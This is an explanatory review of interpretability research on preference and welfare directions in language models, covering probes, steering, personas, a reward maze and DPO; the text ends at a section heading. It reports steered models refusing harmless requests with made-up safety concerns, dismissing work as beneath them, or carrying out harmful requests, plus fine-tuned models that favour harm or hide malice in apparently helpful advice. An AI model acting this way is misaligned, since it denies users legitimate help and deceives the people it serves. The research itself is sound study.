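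In a follow-up, the copied activation flipped 84% of choices when the receiving prompt contained the original tasks, but only 31% when it contained two unrelated tasks. The activation therefore carried at least two kinds of information, a signal to pick a certain position regardless of which task is there and a signal that depends on the task itself. Gilg and colleagues tentatively propose that the model computes each task's value at that task's own tokens, compares the two, and stores the result at the end of the message.

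In neuroeconomics, a "common currency" is a scale that lets an animal compare unlike things, such as food and rest. Williams considers the steering result the strongest evidence so far that a language model has something like a common currency when it makes a choice. He adds that such a scale need not involve pleasure or pain, since a bored participant in an economics experiment can compare values without feeling either.

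### Changing what the model likes

The probe's score for a task changes when the model's preferences change, which suggests that the vector doesn't encode a fixed property of the task. Gilg and colleagues tested this by adding instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese." The instructions changed both how often the model chose tasks about cheese and how the probe scored those tasks. For tasks on the topics named in the instructions, the change in how often the model chose a task and the change in its score correlated at about 0.95.

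To test whether the probe was only responding to the presence of "adore" near "cheese", Gilg and colleagues gave the model conflicting preferences. For example, they told it that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious, then offered it a mathematics problem about cheese. The instruction didn't specify which preference should take priority. Changes in the probe's scores still had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in the model's choices.

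The most fine-grained test used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence. One version might say that the character is fascinated by TED talks on AI, and the other that the character finds them painfully dull. The researchers compared how the probe scored 50 tasks under each version. The task related to the changed sentence showed the largest difference in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

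These tests keep the task fixed, so they are good evidence that the vector depends on the context as well as the task. They are weaker evidence that the model has a preference, because the results would be the same if it only inferred from the biography which task the character would like and represented that.

### Characters with opposite preferences

A persona is the character a model plays. Gemma plays a helpful Assistant by default, but a prompt can make it play someone else. Gilg and colleagues wrote prompts for six other personas: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character called Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting.

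They took 500 harmful requests and paired each with a benign request on the same topic. For each request, they inserted a reply that carried it out, then measured the preference vector's score at the end of the reply. On average, harmful conversations scored 4.52 points lower than benign ones under the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. The text encoder's probe scored harmful conversations lower in both cases, by 3.23 points under the Assistant and 1.01 points under the evil persona.

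The reversal is smaller than the original difference. Gilg and colleagues tested two models at two positions, and the reversal appeared only in Gemma at the end of the reply. Harmful requests still scored below benign ones in Qwen at that position, and in both models at the end of the user's message, before any reply. So in Gemma the vector may be responding partly to whether the reply suits the character, and not only to how much the character wants the task.

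Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant's probe could predict the other personas' choices. They measured each persona's utilities, then applied the probe to activations recorded while the model played that persona. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.243, even though those utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146. A probe that could predict only the Assistant's preferences should have shown a slightly negative correlation with the evil persona's.

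This is good evidence that the personas share something, but a correlation of 0.243 explains only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. The result also changed during the project. In the earlier report, the Assistant's probe predicted the utilities of the villain Damien Kross with a correlation of −0.16, though that analysis used a different pool of tasks, a neighbouring token and the layer just before. A probe trained on another villain predicted Kross's utilities with a correlation of 0.68, so the activations did contain information about his preferences, but in a form that the Assistant's probe could not use.

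Results for the full set of personas are more consistent. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of the seven personas, including the Assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the tested persona's utilities better than the similarity between the two personas' utilities would suggest. The mean correlation was about 0.44.

The seven vectors are not very similar, with a mean cosine of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. They could still reflect a shared representation, because vectors with low cosine similarity can give correlated readings. But changing the persona changes the vector far more than removing a whole source of tasks does, which never brought the cosine below 0.705.

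The probes are also biased towards the persona they were trained on. Across pairs of personas other than the Assistant, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona used to train it, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations it was applied to. This bias matters for using such a probe as a monitor. It also counts against the idea that the vector measures a general quality of tasks that every persona recognises, because such a vector would match both sets of utilities equally well on average. Training a probe on four personas, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

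### "Good", "favoured" or "as instructed"?

Given the persona results, the vector probably represents what the current character favours rather than goodness in a fixed moral sense. If it represented fixed moral goodness, cruelty would score low no matter who was speaking. Emotion directions in Claude seem to work similarly. Williams notes that Claude uses the same representations for the emotions of the user, the Assistant and characters in a story.

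This allows a broader kind of reuse than a moral direction would. Kindness for the Assistant and cruelty for Damien Kross could both lie at the favourable end of the same scale. But the model could also represent the character's likes without sharing them, as a novelist does. Williams makes the related point that an actor can keep track of an injured character's pain without feeling any. The distinction may matter little for predicting behaviour while the model stays in character, because it acts on the character's preferences.

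A different explanation is that the vector measures compliance with the persona prompt. The evil prompt tells Gemma to seek out harmful tasks, and the vector may simply mark whatever satisfies the instructions. Gilg and colleagues offer several replies:

- Steering can make the evil persona choose a benign task. If the vector increased obedience to the persona prompt, adding it to either task should have pushed the model towards the harmful one.
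- Steering still worked when the persona prompt appeared in an earlier message. The probability of choosing the steered task then ranged from 0.099 to 0.901, compared with 0.059 to 0.941 when the prompt and the tasks were in the same message.
- The probe learned from the Assistant's choices, which involved no persona prompt.
- The Assistant's probe also worked on versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose training, rather than a prompt, gave them a character.

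Steering the ordinary Assistant in open conversation gives another reason to doubt the compliance account, because Gemma refused some requests at both extremes. It refused harmless requests and cited made-up safety concerns when enough of the vector was subtracted. When enough was added, it sometimes turned down work as beneath it, although it also became more likely to carry out harmful requests.

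The first reply is the strongest, because it separates the steered task from the one the prompt favours. But it relies on adding a large artificial signal, and the vector could mean something slightly different in normal use. Adding the vector might, for instance, make a task more salient, so that the model picks whichever task stands out. Gilg and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out every account based on salience or instruction-following. Salience alone would not easily explain why the probe predicts utilities from tasks the model saw one at a time.

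They also used the vector to steer the evil persona in open conversation. A language model rated how evil each reply was, and the average rating rose from 3.14 to 4.9. The same steering left the Assistant near the bottom of the scale, at 1.02, so the vector does not encode evil. But in one published example, the unsteered model refused to play the evil persona, so part of the increase may come from the model no longer objecting as the Assistant, rather than from a stronger preference for cruelty in the evil persona.

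### Where sharing breaks down

Testing whether learned preferences reuse a general good-versus-bad direction requires models whose weights have changed, because prompting a model to adopt a persona doesn't teach it anything lasting. The evidence from such models is mixed. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples that included many responses from a sadistic character. The resulting model chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs that offered one, while keeping most of its general ability.

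Each model's own probe predicted its utilities from its activations, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for this sadist. But the direction found for one model barely predicted the other's preferences. The correlation was −0.10 when the Assistant's probe was used on the sadist, and +0.05 when the sadist's probe was used on the Assistant. Gilg and colleagues think the training may have installed a preference structure at least partly separate from the Assistant's.

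The results for Llama-3.1-8B were different. A probe trained on the ordinary model predicted the utilities of all the character-trained versions better than the similarity between their preferences and the ordinary model's would suggest. One version had learned to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the ordinary model's, but 0.25 with the probe's predictions, similar to the result for Gemma's prompted evil persona.

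Llama and Qwen differ in size and design, and the two experiments used different training data, so it is too early to say that prompts preserve a shared direction and training destroys it. As with truth, a probe trained on both characters might also find a direction that the narrow probes missed. Still, if a general good-versus-bad direction encoded every learned preference, it should have been easy to see in the sadist, whose likes and dislikes are extreme.

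Steering shows a similar gap, changing Gemma's choices by 94 percentage points but Qwen's by only 6 at the best layer. Increasing the steering strength fortyfold left the effect in Qwen between 5 and 17 points, with no clear trend. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and steering at a single layer often works less well in such models. So far, the evidence that a preference vector controls choices between tasks comes only from Gemma.

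Even in Gemma, other directions besides this vector predict preferences. Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process, so that each new direction was perpendicular to the earlier ones. On tasks similar to those in training, the later probes worked almost as well as the original. On new topics, performance collapsed after the first removal, which suggests that the later probes relied on facts specific to each topic.

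That result favours a single general direction for the Assistant, but the persona tests complicate it. Across prompts that changed the model's preferences, the second direction predicted the new utilities about as well as the original, with median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58. A third direction worked for some personas but worked poorly for those that reversed the model's usual preferences. Gilg and colleagues conclude that shifts between personas involve at least two dimensions.

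Removing the preference vector left nearly all of Gemma's choices unchanged. This may be partly because several directions carry the same information, so the model can use the others. A stronger test would remove a whole set of directions at once. If the choices still didn't change, the model would probably be using something the probes had missed.

Gilg and colleagues called the preference representation "largely shared across personas" in their ICML 2026 abstract, but wrote more cautiously in a later revision that "some preference information transfers across the prompted personas we test". The later wording fits the evidence better, given the modest correlations, the low cosine similarities and the results for the sadist persona.

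### Does sharing depend on model size?

Gilg and colleagues suggest that model size may matter. Their clearest evidence of sharing comes from Gemma, which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and their two clearest failures come from Qwen, which has 122 billion. A smaller model may have to compress the preferences of many characters into a shared set of directions, while a larger one has room to keep them separate.

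The comparison is weak because the two models differ in more than size. Qwen also uses only about 10 billion of its parameters per token, so by that measure it is smaller than Gemma. The positive result in Llama, which has 8 billion parameters, fits the suggestion, but it adds only one model, from a third family.

Other studies have found that larger models have more orderly preferences. Mazeika and colleagues report that these preferences contain fewer cycles and fit a utility function better, and that probes predict the utilities more accurately. They also find that the utilities of different models become more alike with size, and attribute this to overlapping pretraining data. If so, pretraining shapes what models favour, though it could do this without creating a single direction for later training to use.

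In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) found that several measures of a model's apparent wellbeing agree more closely as models grow. They showed each model pairs of past conversations as if it had taken part in them, then asked which had made it happier. They also asked it to rate single conversations from 1 to 7. Williams reports that the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models, with closer agreement in more capable ones.

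Ren and colleagues also estimated a zero point, which ordinary utilities lack. On the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* page, creative work scores +1.32 and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards score −1.63. Inputs optimised only to win forced choices also raised the models' reported happiness and made their replies more positive. This suggests that choices, self-reports and tone have a common source. That would support a general scale of good and bad, although the source might instead be a consistent idea of how a friendly assistant ought to answer.

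Ren and colleagues provide limited evidence about the models' internals. Linear probes in twelve open models predicted preferences between conversations with 82.9% accuracy, close to the 84.6% achieved by the utilities. But as Williams points out, Ren and colleagues did not steer along the probes' directions, so the models might not use those directions to choose.

Different measures of a model's preferences can agree more closely within each persona even as the personas share less. Ren and colleagues compared measures of the same model, mostly in its default persona, whereas Gilg and colleagues compared different personas. A large model could have one well-organised scale that governs both the Assistant's choices and its self-reports, and a separate scale for a sadistic persona.

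A model's size may not affect whether it has a usable direction. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of a "pain direction", which responds to harm aimed at the model. This direction was about as easy to find in models with 2 billion parameters as in those with 72 billion. Size might instead affect how consistently a model uses such a direction, or how many characters share it. To find out, researchers could repeat the persona tests on several sizes of one model family, with the same tasks, prompts and fine-tuning data.

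## What reinforcement learning does when the task has no good or bad content

Betley and colleagues' model became broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code, but pretraining text already associates insecure code with hackers, fraud and negligence. A model that learns to produce such code may become worse in general because of what the code suggests about its author. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes two comparisons from the original experiments that support this explanation. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code with a harmless educational purpose. The code in the educational examples was still insecure, so its stated purpose must have made the difference.

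Those models learned from example answers, but rewarding a model for insecure code would leave the same ambiguity. If the model became worse in general, the reward or the meaning of the code could be the cause. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers need a task in which the rewarded choice is neither good nor bad before training.

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) built a task with no good or bad content. (Their conference abstract is titled *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*.) They concluded that reinforcement learning uses a direction the model already has, which tracks how well things are going relative to the model's goals. They call this direction the functional welfare axis. "Functional" means that they define it by its role in the model's behaviour, and they don't claim that the model experiences anything.

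### The emoji maze

The task is a maze on a grid, and each tile shows one of three emoji. Stepping on a triangular ruler gives a reward, stepping on a card index gives a punishment (a negative reward), and stepping on a receipt gives a very small penalty. Han and colleagues nicknamed the tiles Gold, Mold and Path, but those words never appear in the model's input.

According to Williams, each prompt gives the model's coordinates and the emoji to its north, east, south and west, without a picture of the maze, and the model replies with one letter. A tile becomes a punished one after the model visits it, so the model can't safely retrace its steps.

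The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. The rewards adjust the model's weights directly and don't have to appear in its input.

This procedure doesn't require the model to represent rulers as good. A rule like "if there is a ruler to the east, answer E" would be enough, and training could store that rule in directions that have no effect outside the maze.

### The reward and punishment vectors

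Han and colleagues sorted the trained model's runs by the tile on which they ended. They averaged the activations for each group, reading them at the token where the model gives the move that leads to the tile. Write these averages as R for rewarded, P for punished and N for neutral. Then:

- the reward vector is R − (P + N)/2;
- the punishment vector is P − (R + N)/2.

The prompt shows the neighbouring tiles, so the model has the information to tell what it is about to step on. The vectors therefore concern an upcoming outcome. As a control, Han and colleagues also computed both vectors in the model before maze training.

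As the model learned the maze, the two vectors came to point in almost opposite directions. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) repeated the training and found a cosine of −0.95 at the layer where the vectors were most opposed, compared with −0.947 in the original. Before training, the lowest cosine at any layer was −0.573, and the average across layers was +0.155. The lowest cosine fell as the model earned more reward, then levelled off from training step 50.

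Han and colleagues interpreted the vectors with the logit lens, which puts a vector through the model's final step, where activations are normally converted into scores for possible next tokens. The punishment vector promoted tokens related to failure and impossibility, and the reward vector showed the opposite pattern. Failure and impossibility are not themes in a prompt about rulers, receipts and compass directions.

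The reward vector also fell on the pleasant side of the main dimension that separates pleasant from unpleasant emotion concepts, and the punishment vector fell on the unpleasant side. The control vectors from before training did not divide this way.

But the overlap with that dimension is small. Williams gives the cosine between it and the axis running from punishment to reward as +0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees). Random directions in a model of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the overlap is probably real. However, it accounts for only about 1.4% of the axis's squared length. The axis can still sort emotions by pleasantness because emotions differ so much along that dimension. The emotion result is therefore weak evidence that "going well" and "pleasant" are the same direction.

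### Effects outside the maze

Han and colleagues then steered the model with the vectors on tasks unrelated to the maze. Adding the punishment vector had four main effects:

- The model gave more negative answers to questions about its own state and about the emoji, as rated by another language model.
- It became less confident. After answering a factual question, the model had to say whether its answer was correct, and the probability of "True" fell.
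- It backtracked far too often on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one example, the model repeatedly announced mistakes, promised to start again, and ended with "Wait — I don't know."
- It refused more requests.

Adding the reward vector or subtracting the punishment vector had the opposite effects. If a direction only damaged the model's reasoning, adding it might cause backtracking and low confidence, but subtracting it would be unlikely to make the model more confident and more positive about itself.

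Activations were also further towards the reward end of the axis when the model had answered correctly, both in mathematics and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. This held among answers given with similar confidence, so the axis doesn't only measure the model's confidence.

However, an axis that responded only to praise and correction would pass the mathematics test. The prompt included "That's right" or "That's wrong" after each answer, and Han and colleagues read the activation immediately after this feedback. Such an axis would also pass the comparison at equal confidence if the feedback came first, because the feedback indicates which answers were correct. Reading the activation along the axis before any feedback would show whether the axis reflects the model's own estimate of success.

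### Did the direction exist before training?

The emoji could have had associations that were overlooked. Rulers suggest precision, for example, and card indexes suggest tedious office work. Han and colleagues therefore also trained models with the rewarded and punished emoji swapped. The effects depended on which emoji was rewarded, which rules out any explanation based on the meaning of a particular emoji.

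The results also held across model families, model sizes, and reinforcement learning algorithms, and in models with and without instruction tuning. They held whether training changed all of the model's weights or only a small set of added ones. The axis is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

The main evidence that the axis already existed comes from adding the trained model's vectors to the model as it was before maze training. Steering with them changed sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal much as it did in the trained model. Such an organised response would be unexpected if maze training had created the direction, so the model's later layers must already have responded to at least part of it.

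In the untrained model, the axis tracked correct answers but did not distinguish rewarded tiles from punished ones. This is what recruitment predicts, because the direction existed before training, and training changed where the maze moves fell along it. This is also stronger evidence for recruitment than Ward and colleagues found for backtracking, because their direction never made the base model backtrack.

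The main model was already instruction-tuned before maze training, but Han and colleagues also found the effects in models that had only been pretrained. Post-training therefore isn't needed to create the axis, although it may strengthen the axis or change what the axis responds to.

Steering doesn't show how much of the change made by maze training lies along the old direction. Suppose the reward vector is 0.28 times an old direction plus 0.96 times a new one at right angles to it. Adding 10 units of the vector would move activations 2.8 units along the old direction, which might be enough to change the untrained model's confidence, even though about 92% of the vector's squared length would come from the new direction. Han has acknowledged that functional welfare may be only one part of what reward acts on.

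These effects also don't show that the trained model needs the axis to solve the maze. The axis could reflect how well a move is going while a separate mechanism picks the move. Ablating the axis and running the model in the maze again would test this. If the model still found rulers, the learned preference would be stored at least partly outside the axis, as seems to be true of Gemma's choices between tasks.

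### How opposite are reward and punishment?

The way the vectors are calculated makes them likely to point in somewhat opposite directions. With only rewarded and punished runs, the vectors would be R − P and P − R, which are exact opposites whatever the activations are. Han and colleagues included neutral runs to avoid this, but each vector still contrasts one group with the neutral runs and the other group pooled together, which lowers the cosine. If R, P and N formed an equilateral triangle, they would not lie on a scale from bad to good, but the cosine would still be −0.5. The lowest cosine before training, −0.573, is close to that.

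Even a cosine near −0.95 doesn't require the three averages to lie on a line. For example, put R at (2, 0), P at (−2, 0) and N at (0, 1). Then:

- the reward vector is (2, 0) − (−1, 0.5) = (3, −0.5);
- the punishment vector is (−2, 0) − (1, 0.5) = (−3, −0.5);
- their cosine is (−9 + 0.25) / 9.25 ≈ −0.946.

This is almost exactly the reported value. But the vectors measured from the neutral average alone are (2, −1) and (−2, −1), and their cosine is only −0.6.

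Han and colleagues made this second kind of comparison in a follow-up analysis, subtracting only the neutral average from each of the other two. The resulting vectors still pointed in opposing directions. If the three averages had formed an equilateral triangle, the cosine would have been +0.5, so pooling can't fully explain the opposition. Han says the neutral runs lie somewhere between the other two, but in "more of a triangle than a straight line".

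That supports a scale from punishment to reward, plus something that rewarded and punished moves share and neutral ones lack. A single number for how well things are going would not capture this shared part, which could be that both kinds of move have important consequences, while stepping onto a receipt changes little.

### Is reward necessary?

The effects largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model example moves but no rewards. The effects therefore aren't specific to learning from reward.

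Both methods make some moves more expected than others. A model trained on examples from a good player learns that it shouldn't step on a card index, even though it is never punished for doing so. The axis may therefore track whether the model is doing what the situation calls for. This would fit with how Jiang and colleagues found the value axis, since they didn't train the model in a reinforcement learning environment.

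Skill at the maze could also affect what the vectors represent. A trained model presumably steps on a punished tile mainly when it makes a mistake or has no better move, since the tiles behind it have become punished ones. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* also reports that the trained model chooses its moves more deterministically. The punishment vector may therefore partly represent being stuck or unsure, which would explain the tokens about impossibility, the low confidence and the backtracking without appealing to badness. Comparing rewarded and punished moves that the model made with equal certainty would help test this.

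### "Going well" and "good"

How well an activity is going is different from how desirable it is. Someone can win a game they find dull, or fail at something they love. Williams gives the example of a cool-headed chess player who tracks their position without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. He also points out that people often grow more anxious as they near a goal, and that a pleasant smell can be good without helping anyone achieve anything.

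A language model could separate the two in the same way, by representing an attempt to write a scam email as going well while still representing scams as bad. A skilful scam email should then score high on a direction for success and low on a direction for desirability. In the maze, success and desirability always coincide, because the ruler is desirable only in the sense that reaching it counts as success.

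Han had expected the trained model to like the rewarded ruler emoji and wrote some of the sentiment questions to test this. The results were unclear, and he left the analysis out of the paper. Based on informal observations, he now thinks the model does not "like" the emoji outside the maze, though he stresses that nobody on the team studied this rigorously. If he is right, training led the model to choose rulers in the maze without changing its attitude to rulers in general.

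The effect on refusal fits both interpretations. Adding the punishment vector could make a request seem bad, which would lead a safety-trained model to decline it. It could also make the task seem likely to fail, so that the model says it can't help. A vector that promotes tokens about impossibility could easily have this second effect. The steered model's stated reasons would help distinguish the two, since "this would be harmful" would suggest the first and "I am unable to do this" the second.

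Han and colleagues compare their axis to the common currency of neuroeconomics. Williams replies that a scale that applies to many situations is a common currency only if the agent also uses it to compare options or learn from outcomes. Han and colleagues do not report separate values for the moves available in the maze, or evidence that the model uses the axis to update what it will do later. Backtracking could be a simple comparison between carrying on and trying something else, but the experiments don't establish this.

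Gilg and colleagues' preference vector is closer to a common scale for comparing options, because it applies to options before the model picks one and can change the choice. Han and colleagues' axis concerns an outcome that has occurred or is about to occur. The two could still share a component. Measuring both in the same model, on tasks it tends to choose but fails and tasks it tends to avoid but completes, would show how much they differ.

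Williams also suggests testing whether the axis tracks other people's success when the model only observes them attempting a task. If it does, the axis represents how well things are going for whoever the text is about, rather than specifically how well the model is meeting its own goals.

To test whether maze training makes the ruler itself desirable, researchers could give the trained model ordinary sentences about drawing or carpentry and check whether the word "ruler" had moved towards the reward end. They would compare it with the same word in models that had learned to avoid rulers. A clear shift would suggest that training had attached value to the object as well as to the moves that reach it.

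## What preference optimisation changes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of existing answers, one preferred and one rejected, whereas maze training rewards a model for its own moves. Developers use DPO to shape how chat models answer people, so it is closer than maze training to the way models acquire their everyday preferences.

### The loss and its implicit reward

Before direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers usually trained models on human preferences in two steps. They first trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers to give each answer a numerical score. Then they used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to get the same result without a separate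 reward model.

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let π_ref be the reference model, which is normally a copy from just before DPO. For any reward r, the model that best balances reward against drift has the form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The constant β sets how heavily drift counts. Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula around, so that any trained model implies a reward:

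r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

This is the implicit reward. It measures how much more likely training has made an answer, on a logarithmic scale. An answer whose probability hasn't changed has an implicit reward of 0, and one that has become less likely has a negative reward. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the DPO loss is:

L = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between the two rewards into a probability, and the loss falls as the gap grows. For example, suppose that training raises "grapefruit" from 25% to 80% and lowers "accordion" from 25% to 5%. With β = 0.1, the value that Jiang and colleagues used:

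- the implicit reward of "grapefruit" is 0.1 × log(0.80/0.25) ≈ 0.12;
- the implicit reward of "accordion" is 0.1 × log(0.05/0.25) ≈ −0.16;
- the gap is about 0.28, and σ(0.28) ≈ 0.57.

Before training, the gap was 0 and σ was 0.5. The model is now 16 times as likely to say "grapefruit" as "accordion", but the loss has only dropped from 0.69 to 0.56. Each update weights a pair by how wrongly the implicit reward ranks it. This pair's weight has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.43, so training would keep widening the gap.

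The implicit reward in DPO compares the output probabilities of the trained model and a reference model, which the trained model can't access when it runs. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model contains a score for each answer. Like the utilities fitted to a model's choices, the reward also has no natural zero, so it can rank answers to the same prompt but can't show that any of them is good. A model might use a good-versus-bad direction to reduce the DPO loss, but the loss doesn't require one.

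### How a model could learn a word without valuing it

When the answer is a single token, there is a simpler way to learn the preference. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation h with an output vector e for that token. As *MetaSteer* (2026) sets out, the gap between the preferred and rejected tokens is then:

log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = h · (e₊ − e₋)

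For this pair, the loss pushes h towards the output vector for "grapefruit" and away from the one for "accordion". The rejected word changes from pair to pair, but "grapefruit" is always the preferred one. The model could therefore learn the preference by making "grapefruit" a more likely output, without any change along a general good-versus-bad direction. This is the natural null hypothesis for the word experiment.

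In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO mostly works by adding one shared vector to a model's activations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two public preference datasets and compared its final-layer activations before and after training. The changes on different prompts were nearly parallel, with cosines to the average change in the high 0.9s. Subtracting this average change brought the model's behaviour close to what it had been before DPO.

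The evidence isn't enough to support Raina and colleagues' conclusion that DPO teaches models to act as if they had certain values, not to believe in them. The shared vector could be an old direction for good answers or a new one that mostly changes tone and format, and its consistency across prompts is compatible with both. A vector that shifts every prompt by the same amount also can't represent which particular things the model prefers.

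### What the value axis measures

In the guessing games that Jiang and colleagues used to build the value axis, the player has up to five attempts at each paragraph, each scored +1 or −1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns in the style of Qwen3-8B, which let the researchers decide when the player discovered the hidden rule. Qwen only read the conversations. The axis runs from the text before a paragraph satisfies the rule to the text after it does.

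At layers 21 and 22, the axis also separated these two kinds of text for 25 rules not used to build it, with a score above 0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, the text after the rule is satisfied always comes later in the paragraph, so the score could partly reflect position.

The mathematics results are more informative. Qwen attempted 455 competition problems, and Jiang and colleagues then asked it whether each answer was correct. The activation was further along the axis for the reply "yes" than for "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed. Steering the model towards high value also made it more likely to say that its answer would be correct and less likely to say that it would be incorrect. The value axis is therefore not just a direction for saying yes, though the Valence-Assent Axis might be.

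But the axis measures more than success. Working solutions to programming problems scored higher than corrupted copies, and the difference was clearest when the researchers shuffled the lines, followed by when they replaced variable names with single letters. Renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working, yet it was easier to detect on the axis than a real bug. The axis may therefore respond partly to how well written the code looks.

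The tokens the axis promotes are also mixed. They include Chinese phrases for "bonus points" and "figure out a way", which Jiang and colleagues describe as positive encouragement. But the two most strongly promoted tokens mean "other problems" and "omission". These words fit checking and continuing work at least as well as a general idea of goodness.

### Fifty preferred words

Averaged across the 50 models, DPO raised the rate at which a model picked its preferred word from a list from 27% to 88%. The rate at which that word ranked highest on the value axis rose much less, from 21% to 36.2%. So after training, in at least about 52% of trials (88 − 36.2), the model picked its preferred word even though another option ranked higher on the axis. The models therefore can't simply be picking the word that ranks highest on the axis.

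The rise on the axis is still fairly consistent, since 44 of the 50 words ranked highest more often after training. Jiang and colleagues also trained ten models to avoid a word, and that word then ranked lowest 27.3% of the time, up from 21.9%.

The null hypothesis doesn't predict that the rise would also appear in ordinary sentences, such as one about cruise-ship entertainers who play the accordion. The researchers placed these sentences in the model's reply and read the activation at the preferred word. A model could learn to output "accordion" more often without changing how a middle layer represents the word once it is in the text.

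One possible explanation is that training makes an output seem expected, and expected outputs score higher. Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which involves no rejected answers. Training on school mathematics problems or science questions raised the axis score of answers to new questions from the same benchmark, but not of answers to a separate mathematics benchmark. Practised answers and preferred words could both score higher because the model has learned that they are the right output in that context.

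Jiang and colleagues gave 20 of the word-trained models 225 coding problems and told them to use a given word in the names of the solution and its variables. When the word was the model's preferred one, the solutions had fewer lines, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds). Control words had no such effect, and avoided words had the opposite effect. Steering towards high value also shortens code and removes comments, so the preferred word seems to make the model more confident in an unrelated task.

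The extra confidence is not necessarily justified. In one published example, a model that preferred "keyboard" gave wrong solutions to a number problem both with that word and when it had to use "harmonica", but the "keyboard" solution had about half as many comment lines.

The shorter code may also have a simpler explanation. In the word task, a complete reply is one word, as in the published example of a test prompt. If the training replies had the same form, the model may have learned that little needs to follow the preferred word. Training to avoid a word would teach it that more needs to follow that word. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could hold the activation's position on the value axis constant while the model writes code. If the preferred word still made the code shorter, confidence along the axis would not be the cause.

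### Raising an option's value before the choice

If the value axis drove preferences, it should affect an option before the model picks it, but it failed this test. In ten of the trained models, DPO raised the rate at which the preferred word ranked highest on the axis from 24.1% to 35.9% in the reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% in the user's list. Before DPO, the model picked a given option about 38% of the time without steering. It picked that option less often when Jiang and colleagues pushed the option's tokens strongly along the axis in either direction.

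Jiang and colleagues got a different result with another direction from the same games, which they call the boundary axis. It runs from the paragraph in which the player discovers the rule, before any +1, to the next paragraph, after the first +1. After DPO, the preferred word ranked highest on this axis more often in both the list and the reply. Steering an option along the axis made the original model pick it 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. They suggest that the axis represents how good something is, in the sense of being likely to earn the user's approval.

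The boundary axis is the better candidate for reuse. It already influenced choices somewhat before DPO, and DPO then moved the preferred word along it. But steering has an average effect of only 6.4 percentage points across ten words. The two paragraphs also differ in whether the player has just received praise, so the axis may partly represent recent feedback. Ablating the boundary axis in the trained models would show whether their new preferences depend on it.

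### Two meaningless zones

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser attached valence to something meaningless and checked whether the model then preferred it.

The valence vector comes from short first-person passages about four pleasant states, such as relief and contentment, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread and frustration. In one pleasant passage, soup simmers while the narrator has nowhere to be before dark, and in an unpleasant one, a login page keeps rejecting a password. The vector is the average activation on the pleasant passages minus the average on the unpleasant ones, with the ten main directions of variation in neutral text removed.

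In each session, the model visits two zones with arbitrary names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. It visits each one six times and writes a few sentences about its experience there. Berg and Kaiser steer the model with the valence vector during visits to one randomly chosen zone, but not the other. They then switch steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

When the model is steered positively while describing a zone, it writes a more pleasant description and later tends to choose that zone. This result is unsurprising on its own, because the descriptions are still visible when the model chooses. An unsteered reader might also prefer a zone with birdsong to one with flickering lights and a sense of dread. Berg and Kaiser call the influence of the visible descriptions the text channel.

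The steering could also leave a trace in the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token that the model uses when processing later tokens. Two caches built from the same text can differ if the model was steered while building one of them.

The fixed-text design isolates this hidden trace:

1. The model writes all 12 descriptions without steering.
2. It processes the finished text again, with steering applied only during visits to one zone.
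3. It also processes the same text with no steering at all.
4. With steering off, it chooses between the zones using each cache.

Berg and Kaiser measure the choice by its margin, the log probability of the steered zone minus that of the other zone. In one session with OLMo-2-32B, an open model, the margin was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 after positive steering at full strength. The model would have chosen the steered zone anyway, but steering raised the odds in favour of that zone from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1. The wording was identical in every condition, and on average the margin rose with more positive steering and fell with more negative steering.

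### Checking that valence causes the effect

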